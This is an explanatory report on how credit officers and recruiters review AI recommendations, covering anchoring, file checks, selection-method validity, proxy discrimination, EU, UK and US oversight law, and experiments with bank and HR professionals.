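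The intervention also has to be feasible. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a reviewer's ability to intervene, which depends on authority, skill and willingness, from whether the intervention is practical in the circumstances. A manager can rewatch one applicant's video, but if 150 of 400 applicants' videos have poor audio, the manager probably can't rewatch all 150 and should alert the technicians.

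Watching the video after seeing the score also has a drawback. Sterz and colleagues describe how a score can act as an anchor, drawing people's attention to whatever fits it. A manager who has seen the 48 may notice every hesitation in the recording. One remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgment before they see the output. Another is to force them to think about the case for a while first, which seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, though people like the system less.

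Employers that require a written report for every override may make reviewers pay more attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that even well-meaning reviewers may then let a bad recommendation stand if they can't put their reasons into words. A credit officer with a correct but vague suspicion would need to know enough about lending to turn it into a reason.

### What to check in a loan file

A credit officer may first notice that the file doesn't contain enough information to decide. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) created 48 short profiles of invented job candidates, borrowers and patients to test whether language models treat people differently based on their names. They asked one practitioner in each field to review the profiles, without telling them that the study was about fairness.

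On average, the underwriter rated the 12 loan applications 4.33 out of 5 for realism but only 2.92 for containing enough information. The underwriter said nobody could decide one of them, a small-business loan, without the net cash flow, debt-service coverage, existing obligations and information on the guarantor.

For example, suppose a bakery wants a loan with annual payments of $25,000. Its net cash flow, the money left after running costs, is $90,000 a year. Debt-service coverage is that amount divided by the year's debt payments, so on the new loan alone it is 3.6, which looks very safe. But the bakery already pays $50,000 a year for its ovens and van. With those payments included, coverage is 90,000/75,000, or 1.2, and a fall of more than a sixth in cash flow would leave the bakery unable to pay. A guarantor, who promises to repay if the business can't, may make the loan safer, but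 much less so if the same person has guaranteed three other loans.

The language models tested by Morla and colleagues had to approve or decline every application. In one version of the test, a model could indicate that more information was needed, but it still had to give an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 94% of the loan profiles the researchers wrote as borderline, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, approved 56%. The researchers hadn't given either model a cut-off. A credit officer who sees only "approve" from such a tool can't tell whether the file was strong, or even complete.

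In a consumer loan, the officer can start with income. Verifying it shows that the applicant earned it, but the officer also has to judge whether it will continue. Two applicants may both earn $4,000 a month, one in a permanent job and the other on a contract that ends in March. Their payslips look the same, so the officer has to ask for the contract or know that short contracts are common in that trade.

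A loan's purpose can change how existing debts should be counted. Suppose the permanent employee pays $1,000 a month on debts, including $600 on credit cards, and wants a loan with payments of $350 a month to clear the cards. Software that only adds the new payment to the old ones calculates a debt-to-income ratio of about 34%. If the loan clears the cards, the ratio falls to about 19%. The officer should know this, and that some borrowers run the cards up again, so it may be safer for the bank to pay the card companies directly.

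Reviewers can easily mistake collateral, the property a lender can sell if the borrower defaults, for evidence that the borrower can afford the loan. Collateral reduces the bank's loss and can justify a riskier loan, but it doesn't make the borrower's income steadier. An officer at a bank that has promised affordable lending shouldn't approve a doubtful application just because the house would sell quickly.

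Some clues point to simple data errors, such as an annual bonus entered as monthly pay or a default that belongs to another person with the same name. In these cases, the officer should correct the data and run the model again instead of overriding its recommendation. The model may work well with the correct data, and its new score is probably a better guide than the officer's estimate of that score.

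Published limits often don't settle a case. When Morla and colleagues compared their profiles with official criteria, they found that most of the criteria were minimum requirements or reference points, not decision rules. Nine of the 12 loans weren't mortgages, and no comparable federal threshold applied to them. The researchers had also written several profiles around a debt-to-income limit of 43%, which was part of the US definition of a standard "qualified mortgage" until regulators removed it in 2021. A credit officer who trained before then could easily apply the old limit too.

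### What to check in a job application

The hiring practitioner complained that three of the 24 candidate profiles were impossible to judge because Morla and colleagues hadn't specified the seniority of the opening. Six years of accounting experience might be plenty for a staff accountant and far too little for a finance director, so a recruiter needs to know about the job as well as the CV to judge whether a candidate is suitable.

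The practitioner agreed with the researchers' intended answer on the other 21 profiles. This agreement is between one expert and the people who wrote the cases, so it doesn't show that two recruiters would agree with each other.

A job description may not give the real requirements either. Managers copy old advertisements and leave out relevant facts, such as that the last two people left because of the night shifts. Five of the borderline profiles in AgentFairBench met the published minimum education and experience for the occupation and were doubtful only because of the candidate's performance record. No official criterion covers past performance, so the recruiter has to know what good work in the job looks like.

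Recruiters also need to know the job to judge whether one qualification can substitute for another. Otherwise, they can only trust the software or guess. Suppose an employer asks for a CPA, the American accounting licence, and the software gives a low match to a British chartered accountant. If the job involves signing audit reports in the United States, the licence is required and the low match is correct. If it involves preparing budgets, the British qualification may serve just as well.

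If a career gap matters for the job, the recruiter can ask whether a short course or test could show that the candidate has kept their knowledge.

### Which evidence predicts job performance

A recruiter who doubts a score usually relies on other evidence, such as an interview or a long career, which can also be wrong. Psychologists measure how well a selection method predicts job performance by its criterion validity, usually the correlation between the method's scores and supervisors' later ratings of performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its revised validity estimates with a 1998 summary that the field had relied on for decades.

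In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the answers are scored by a fixed guide. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. The table's last column converts the revised estimates into the chance that the higher scorer of two candidates will also be the better performer, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The conversion assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves.

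| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The estimates fell largely because Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected for a problem related to selective labels. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, performance ratings exist only for a narrow range of scores, and the test looks less useful than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between test scores and performance ratings upwards. According to Sackett and colleagues, earlier reviews calculated this adjustment from studies of applicants and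 then applied it to studies of existing staff, which make up about 80% of the total. Employers had mostly hired those staff by other means, so their test scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do, and a large adjustment exaggerates the test's value.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and colleagues assumed this instead of checking the data. The range of scores among existing staff can narrow for many reasons, such as weak employees leaving and strong ones being promoted. Ones and Viswesvaran cite US Employment Service records, which give the spread of scores in each group of workers, and recommend keeping the higher estimates for cognitive tests.

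In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer that the older analysis of those records put the spread among applicants about 50% above the spread among workers, while they found a difference of only 6% in a newer set of about 38,000 people. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a validity of just 0.22 for cognitive tests in data from this century. The dispute continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues including Ones and Viswesvaran, argues for continuing to use the tests.

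A recruiter can use the table without settling this argument. In both the old and new figures, structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, and years of experience predict it poorly. If software rejects a candidate for having five years of experience instead of eight, the recruiter has good reason to question that. But a recruiter who overturns a rejection because of a pleasant, unplanned chat is also relying on weak evidence.

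The validity of a hiring method varies a lot between settings. Structured interviews do best on average, but the revised figures imply a validity below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. Sackett and colleagues recommend using such averages to identify the methods most likely to work, not to estimate a method's validity for a particular employer. Work samples and knowledge tests make little sense for jobs where people learn the work after they are hired.

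None of this shows whether the AI score is better than the recruiter's alternative. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues did not yet have enough evidence to compare newer methods, such as recorded video interviews and essay-scoring software, with older ones. The recruiter needs a validity figure for the particular tool in a similar job. A structured interview has a better-documented record than a tool whose vendor can't supply that figure.

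### The broken leg

Occasionally a single fact should outweigh everything in the model. In a classic example from 1954 by the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts, usually correctly, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday night. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but anyone can see that the prediction no longer holds.

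A credit officer might learn that the factory where an applicant works will close next month. The model has correct data on the applicant's salary and twelve years of steady employment, but its training data includes nothing about this closure. It makes sense for the officer to override the recommendation and to tell the people who run the model, since every other applicant from that factory has the same problem.

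Most facts are less decisive. Take an applicant with a 5% probability of default at the bank that breaks even at 11.8%. The odds of default are 1 to 19 for the applicant and 1 to 7.5 at the break-even point, so a new fact would have to multiply the applicant's odds by more than about 2.5 (19 divided by 7.5) to justify a refusal. To do that, it must be more than 2.5 times as common among borrowers with the same score who default as among those who repay. This is very likely true of a layoff but probably not of an untidy application form.

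For an applicant with a 10% predicted risk of default, a fact only 1.2 times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay is enough to change the decision. For an applicant at 1%, the fact must be 13 times as common. A small concern can therefore settle a borderline case, but it shouldn't overturn a clear one. Both groups in the comparison should have the same score as the applicant. Otherwise, the officer may double-count something the formula already included, such as irregular income.

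People tend to see too many cases as exceptions to a statistical prediction. "Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment", a 1989 review in *Science* by the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, found that when clinicians could depart from such predictions, they did so too often, and their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. Most of the research it covered concerned medical and psychological judgments, so it doesn't show how often credit officers or recruiters make this mistake.

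A loan officer could easily find reasons to override most recommendations, because almost every file contains something unusual. Suppose the officer would treat any of 50 facts as exceptional, and each appears independently in 2% of files. About 64% of files will then contain at least one, even though each fact is rare. Experience may not correct this habit of overriding, since an officer who refuses a loan on these grounds never learns that the borrower would have repaid.

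Sterz and colleagues note that one hope for human oversight is that people will judge unusual cases better than software does, and that overconfident people override accurate outputs. The same loan officer may do both. Asking the officer to write down the fact behind a disagreement with the model, why the model couldn't have included it, and how much it should change the odds might help separate relevant facts, such as a factory closure, from irrelevant ones, such as an untidy form.

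### Inputs that stand in for a protected trait

A recommendation can also be wrong because an ordinary-looking input acts as a proxy for a trait such as sex or race, even if the trait itself isn't in the data. Suppose hiring software deducts ten points for a career gap of more than two years, and 30% of female applicants have such a gap but only 5% of male applicants do. The software then deducts an average of 3 points from women and half a point from men.

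That difference alone doesn't prove the deduction is unjustified. If people with gaps perform worse in this job, the gap has some predictive value. One check is to compare the performance of women with and without gaps, then do the same for men. If gaps make no difference within either group, the model was probably using them to tell men from women. A recruiter can't do this check from one CV, but can ask whether anyone has done it.

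Even useful evidence can affect groups differently. In the figures Sackett and colleagues collected, the average gap between White and Black candidates is 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. On their revised estimates, structured interviews also predict performance better than the tests. An employer that replaced the test with the interview might therefore narrow the gap without losing predictive accuracy. The case for the interview would still be good on the older estimates, because they show the two methods predicting equally well.

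A single input, such as a name, can suggest several things about a person. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their test, with no profile attached. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They judged the names meant to signal a Black person as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, but never did so for the White names. They also took Hispanic names to belong to someone born abroad in 95% of ratings. A model that reacts to a name may be reacting to any of these associations. The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public.

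Reviewers shouldn't expect to spot such a reaction in a single score. In the four hiring comparisons where the order of the groups was too consistent to be chance, the highest and lowest groups differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The commercial models' scores moved by about 1.8 to 3.5 points on average when the researchers resubmitted the same profile. White men's names got the lowest scores, which is the opposite of what many recruiters would look for. Morla and colleagues say this is the finding they would most expect a new study to overturn.

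Sometimes, though, one file is enough to reveal a problem. When transcription errors have lowered the rating of someone whose first language isn't English, the hiring manager can see the transcript's error rate and set the rating aside without knowing any group averages.

Sterz and colleagues describe hiring managers who have to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to prevent unfairness is to invite people who seem less suitable. But if a candidate's low rating came from a bad transcript, the candidate may not be less suitable, and the manager can check by watching the recording.

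## What laws and supervisors require reviewers to know

Most laws on AI in lending and hiring require a competent reviewer but don't say what the reviewer must be competent in. Those that go into detail mostly require knowledge of the AI system, such as its limits and what its output means. Some lending laws also require competence in lending, but lawmakers wrote them with human decisions in mind, and there is no general equivalent for recruiters.

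### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if its purpose is to select job applicants or to assess the creditworthiness of individuals, as opposed to companies. This would include software that assesses a fishing guide for a mortgage, but not software that assesses a bakery for a loan if the bakery is a company. The Act sets different duties for the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the bank or employer that uses it.

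The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, lists what providers must ensure their systems enable overseers to do. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output, all of which require knowledge of the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is closer to AI literacy because the tendency affects users of any tool. Nothing on the list concerns credit or personnel selection.

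A hiring manager might see a rating of 48 for a video interview. Article 14 plausibly obliges the vendor to disclose that poor audio can lower ratings, and perhaps to display the transcription error rate, but it doesn't oblige anyone to check that the manager can recognise a good answer. The vendor only has to make understanding possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a clear manual and a well-designed screen might be enough.

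Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, here the bank or employer, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act doesn't define competence, but Recital 91, in its explanatory preamble, describes it as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". An employer could cite that phrase to argue that a general AI course makes its recruiters competent.

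There is a good argument that the course isn't enough. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. A recruiter often can't tell whether a rejection is discriminatory without knowing what the job requires. For example, if a tool marks applicants down for career gaps, the recruiter needs to know whether a gap matters in that job. If so, the necessary competence includes domain competence, but no court has settled this.

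The Act's aim also differs from the organisation's. A credit officer who approves loans that lose the bank money may be bad at the job without putting anyone's fundamental rights at risk.

Article 4 sets a separate AI literacy duty for staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. The original version required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The new text states that organisations need not guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual. The lawmakers said a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

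Under Article 4, organisations must still consider the context in which staff will use the system and the people it will affect. A bank should therefore not give its credit officers the same training as its marketing team. But a bank that offers sensible training can probably meet the duty even if one officer learns little from it.

The amendment did not change Article 26(2). Once that article applies, assigning the same officer to oversee a credit model could breach it. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and credit systems until 2 December 2027. It also exempts systems on the market or in use before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that retrains its credit model every year will want to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

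The Act treats banks as having met their duty to monitor the system if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They must still choose competent overseers.

*EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so an organisation can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. Under data protection law, however, a reviewer can change which rules apply.

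### Automated decisions under EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender may still automate a decision in some cases, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person has real influence over the decision.

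Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer has real influence over a decision only if they have the authority and competence to change it. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't specify how much a credit officer must know about credit to be competent.

The EU's Court of Justice showed in 2023 that a reviewer at the end of the process may not be enough. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

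Under the ruling, the reviewer's influence is a question of fact. If credit officers look at the rest of the file and regularly depart from the score, SCHUFA can argue that the bank decides. That argument is much weaker if the only person who sees the file is a front-desk employee who can't change a negative result, even if that employee knows a lot about lending.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the applicant was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used their personal data to reach the result. Providing a mathematical formula would not meet this requirement, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might.

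Someone therefore has to know or be able to find out what the result would have been if the applicant's income had been €300 higher or a late payment had been missing from the record. Credit officers can't work this out from their knowledge of lending alone. They need either a tool that recalculates the score or a colleague who can run the model. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the applicant's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

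The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further for consumer loans. Member states have had to apply its rules since 20 November 2026. It gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid this right by letting a person make the final decision. Consumers can ask for an explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

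An employee who handles such a request needs system knowledge to explain the score and domain competence to reconsider the loan. The directive requires lenders' staff to have appropriate knowledge and competence in granting credit, but it doesn't set a standard for handling these requests. The more specific Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 lists the minimum that staff must know, which includes credit products, how to value the property, and how to assess a consumer's creditworthiness.

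Neither directive addresses whether this knowledge helps staff judge a model's recommendation. An underwriter could fully meet the mortgage standard and still count irregular income twice because nobody had explained that the software already includes it.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR so that a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator, applied this test to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. A person must be able to have real influence on the decision before it takes effect, and must have the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it.

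The ICO's draft guidance is more specific about competence. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (automated decision-making), the ICO expects organisations to train reviewers to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. This is again mostly knowledge of the system. The ICO also doesn't accept spot checks as meaningful involvement.

The ICO illustrates the test with a recruiting manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice studies the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The manager may know the job and the software very well, but doesn't use that knowledge to judge the candidates being rejected.

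This test applies to each candidate separately, so one vacancy can produce both human and automated decisions. The ICO concluded that many employers were automating decisions they believed their managers were making.

Employers can automate decisions if they apply the law's safeguards, which include human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes intervention from human involvement, which takes place while the decision is being made. Intervention means that a person reviews the case afterwards, if the applicant asks, and can change the result. This reviewer may need to know more than someone involved in the original decision, because the applicant will often bring new facts or dispute the old ones.

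The guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO published it for consultation in March (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May and that the ICO planned a final version for the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. By then a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's work.

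A statutory code of practice should follow, probably in 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, so its definition of a competent reviewer will carry more weight than the draft's.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses that already use software for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, defined as a business using the output without human involvement.

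A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who sees scores of 90 and 60 for two salespeople, but doesn't know that the scores predict retention, would arguably fail the first requirement.

The phrase "to make the decision" links knowledge of the output to its purpose. A recruiter who knows what the 90 predicts still needs some idea of how much retention matters in sales. California's rules therefore come closer than the AI Act to requiring domain competence, though they never use the term. They matter more for hiring than for lending because California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers.

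Colorado's SB 26-189 regulates the review that follows an adverse decision. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* reports that the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained to conduct the review, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. In hiring, this evidence would presumably include the CV and the interview recording. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the reviewer must receive sufficient information, including the limits of the AI output and the main factors behind it.

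This is the most detailed description of a reviewer in any of these laws. If Workday's software gives a "Low" skills match to an applicant with a CV in Spanish, the reviewer should have the CV and know that the label may reflect only the language. The reviewer still needs to understand the job to judge whether the applicant is any good, and the act covers that understanding only through its general training requirement.

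The applicant has to ask for the review, and the business must provide it only as far as is commercially reasonable.

The attorney general's draft rules would also require developers to document a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and to explain how to carry out an appropriate human review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. These documents could answer many of a recruiter's questions about a vendor's score. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, gives 1 January 2027 as the attorney general's deadline for adopting rules on what businesses must disclose after an adverse decision.

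### Effective challenge in US banks

US bank supervisors are more precise about expertise, but mostly for people who assess the models themselves rather than those who review individual recommendations. SR 26-2, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies in April 2026, recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically analyse a model and get it changed where necessary. They need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes.

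Suppose a bank offers five-year loans but sets its cut-off using the probability of default within 12 months. A credit officer may notice that many approved customers default in the third year. To challenge the model effectively, someone has to show that 12 months is too short, estimate the resulting losses, and persuade the people responsible to change the cut-off. The officer probably has neither the data nor the standing to do this. A model validation specialist may have both, but might not have noticed the problem without the officer's report.

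The guidance recognises the value of such reports and suggests that developers seek input from users. It also says that using a model well depends on clearly understanding its limitations, and that users benefit from supplementing its output with other information. It calls for technical knowledge and modelling expertise to validate a model, but doesn't set out what a credit officer must know.

Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if managing models poorly leads it to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models may also find it relevant.

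The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly evolving. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion. Banks should apply their own risk management to these tools. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit model built from decision trees but not a language model that reads a small company's accounts and suggests "approve", even though the language model's reasons may be harder to check.

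### Reasons for refusing credit

Having to explain a refusal can show whether anyone at the lender understands it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision, even if the lender used a complicated model. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell applicants that their score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if applicants can't see how a factor relates to their creditworthiness.

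For a scorecard, the commentary describes ways to select the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. This invented example has three factors:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Credit card balances | 40 | 45 | 5 |
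| Recent credit applications | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The main reason is the applicant's time in the current job, followed by recent applications. A credit officer reading the file might have blamed the card balances, because large debts are the usual worry. The officer would then have given the applicant a plausible but mostly wrong reason, and the applicant might have spent a year paying off cards for little benefit.

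The reasons also depend on whether the scoring system or an officer made the decision. If the system rejects the applicant, the reasons must come from the factors it scored, but if the applicant passes and an officer then refuses the loan, they must come from what the officer considered. If an officer refuses an application in a grey band between pass and fail, like the yellow cases at the German bank, the reasons must come from both the scored factors and what the officer considered. An officer who handles these cases has to know which factors the model weighed and be able to put their own judgment into words.

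A lender can give accurate reasons for an unsound refusal. The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of employment" is enough. An officer could copy that phrase from a screen without knowing whether a short time in the job matters for this applicant, who may have moved to a better position in the same trade. US employers have no comparable general duty to tell candidates why they were rejected.

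Lenders also have to consider whether an apparently neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, which lawyers call disparate impact. But in April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, which it writes, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise these claims. The proposal would not change the duty to give reasons.

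Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so job applicants can still sue over it. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015 under housing law, which covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own laws. The policy change probably affects compliance officers more than credit officers, who see one file at a time. But a bank that stops looking for disparate impact will be able to tell its credit officers less about which inputs to be suspicious of. Treating an applicant worse because of race or sex remains illegal, whether the software or the reviewer does it.

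### What the rules leave out

The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who needs the knowledge | What the rule names | Main kind of knowledge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers, with the provider's help | Capacities, limits, output, automation bias | System knowledge, some AI literacy | Applies to hiring and credit from December 2027 |
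| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers | "Necessary competence" | Undefined | Applies from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who work with AI | AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | AI literacy | In force |
| Mortgage Credit Directive | Lenders' staff | Products, property, creditworthiness | Domain competence | In force |
| UK draft guidance | Anyone meaningfully involved | Logic, outputs, limitations, risks | System knowledge | Draft |
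| California's rules | Anyone who counts as involved | How to interpret and use the output | System knowledge, some domain competence | Compliance due January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Reviewers of adverse decisions | Primary evidence, limits, main factors | System knowledge, plus training | Starts January 2027 |
| SR 26-2 | Experts who challenge models | Modelling expertise, model limitations | System knowledge | Non-binding |

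Hiring has no counterpart to the mortgage directive's list, but one could be written. Germany's voluntary standard DIN 33430 sets out what people who assess job candidates should know, and assessors can take an examination on it. An employer could use a similar standard to decide who reviews a hiring tool's recommendations, although passing the examination wouldn't show that a recruiter can spot the tool's mistakes.

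None of the AI rules in the table sets a test that a reviewer must pass. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how an authority could check compliance with Article 14. The authority could use a checklist to confirm that the organisation has trained its reviewers and given them a way to override the system. This takes little work, and two auditors would probably agree on the answers, but a bank could tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors. The authority could instead measure how well people oversee the system in practice. That is more informative but takes more work, and the results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the software.

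A bank could run such a test by planting errors in old files, such as an annual bonus entered as monthly pay. It would mix these files with others it had checked carefully, then count both the planted errors that reviewers catch and the correct recommendations they overturn. A test with few files gives only a rough estimate. If a credit officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

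False alarms are also hard to measure. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the officer's break-even false alarm rate is 6.7%. To be 95% confident that this officer is below that rate, the bank would need to see the officer handle 44 correct recommendations without a false alarm. More accurate software makes it harder to prove that the reviewer helps. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, the break-even rate falls to about 1.2%, and the officer would need to handle 244 correct recommendations without a false alarm.

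Testing a whole team together would give more data, though it could hide a few weak reviewers. The choice of planted errors also matters. The test can show that officers catch data errors, such as a wrongly entered bonus, but leave open whether they judge difficult cases well, because the refusal of an unusual applicant often has no definite right answer. People may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

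### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, sees a more basic problem than missing tests. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they depend on an ability people mostly lack. The research Green reviewed suggested that people judge algorithmic advice poorly and that neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this.

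The policies can then do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt software that it couldn't otherwise justify, and the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review the plan before the agency used the system.

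The objection applies most strongly to laws under which a reviewer's involvement exempts a decision from the rules on automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR and its British and Californian counterparts. Under these laws, an employer has a reason to describe its recruiters as competent, since applicants lose certain protections if the description is accepted. If the recruiters in fact follow the score, applicants get neither those protections nor a real human judgment.

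The AI Act doesn't rely on human review alone. Adding a reviewer doesn't change a system's high-risk status, and the provider must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after those measures. Under the Act, an employer couldn't justify a tool trained on bad data by promising that recruiters will correct its recommendations.

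Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight suggest that a reviewer may fail for lack of time, information or authority, and an organisation can address each of these. Evidence that badly supported reviewers fail doesn't show that well-supported ones would too. Green could fairly reply that the organisation should produce evidence that its reviewers succeed before it relies on them.

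The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in "Humans in the Loop" (2023) that people in automated systems correct errors but may also give reasons, take responsibility or treat an applicant with respect. Someone refused a mortgage may value the chance to explain a period of illness to a person who can reconsider the decision, even if such reviews don't make the bank's decisions more accurate on average. That is a reason to keep the right to human intervention, but not to rely on the reviewer to make an unreliable model safe.

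Green was writing about governments, and part of the remedy doesn't transfer well to private companies, since nobody expects the public to approve a bank's credit model. But the demand for evidence still applies, so before accepting human review as a safeguard, a supervisor could ask a bank to show how many errors its credit officers catch and how many sound recommendations they overturn.

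## Experiments with bankers and recruiters

A bank can rarely tell from its own records which recommendations were wrong, so it usually can't show how many errors its credit officers catch. Researchers can avoid this problem by using applicants whose performance they have already measured. They can also give advice to some participants and not others, or give bad advice on purpose. But the experimental task may have little in common with lending or hiring.

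### The Joint Research Centre's study

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 people who work in banking or human resources (HR) in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

The applicants were real people, but they weren't applying for a real job or loan. In February 2023, 528 members of the public did two tasks. In the first, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and they got 61 right on average. In the second, each person received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points. Borrowers could then send back any amount, including nothing, and they repaid 108 points on average.

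The researchers used these results to train models that predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, gender, nationality and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Both generic models, one for hiring and one for lending, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

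In the summer of 2023, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. HR staff chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to lend to. A third of the participants decided alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic one. Applicants received a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on theirs would not.

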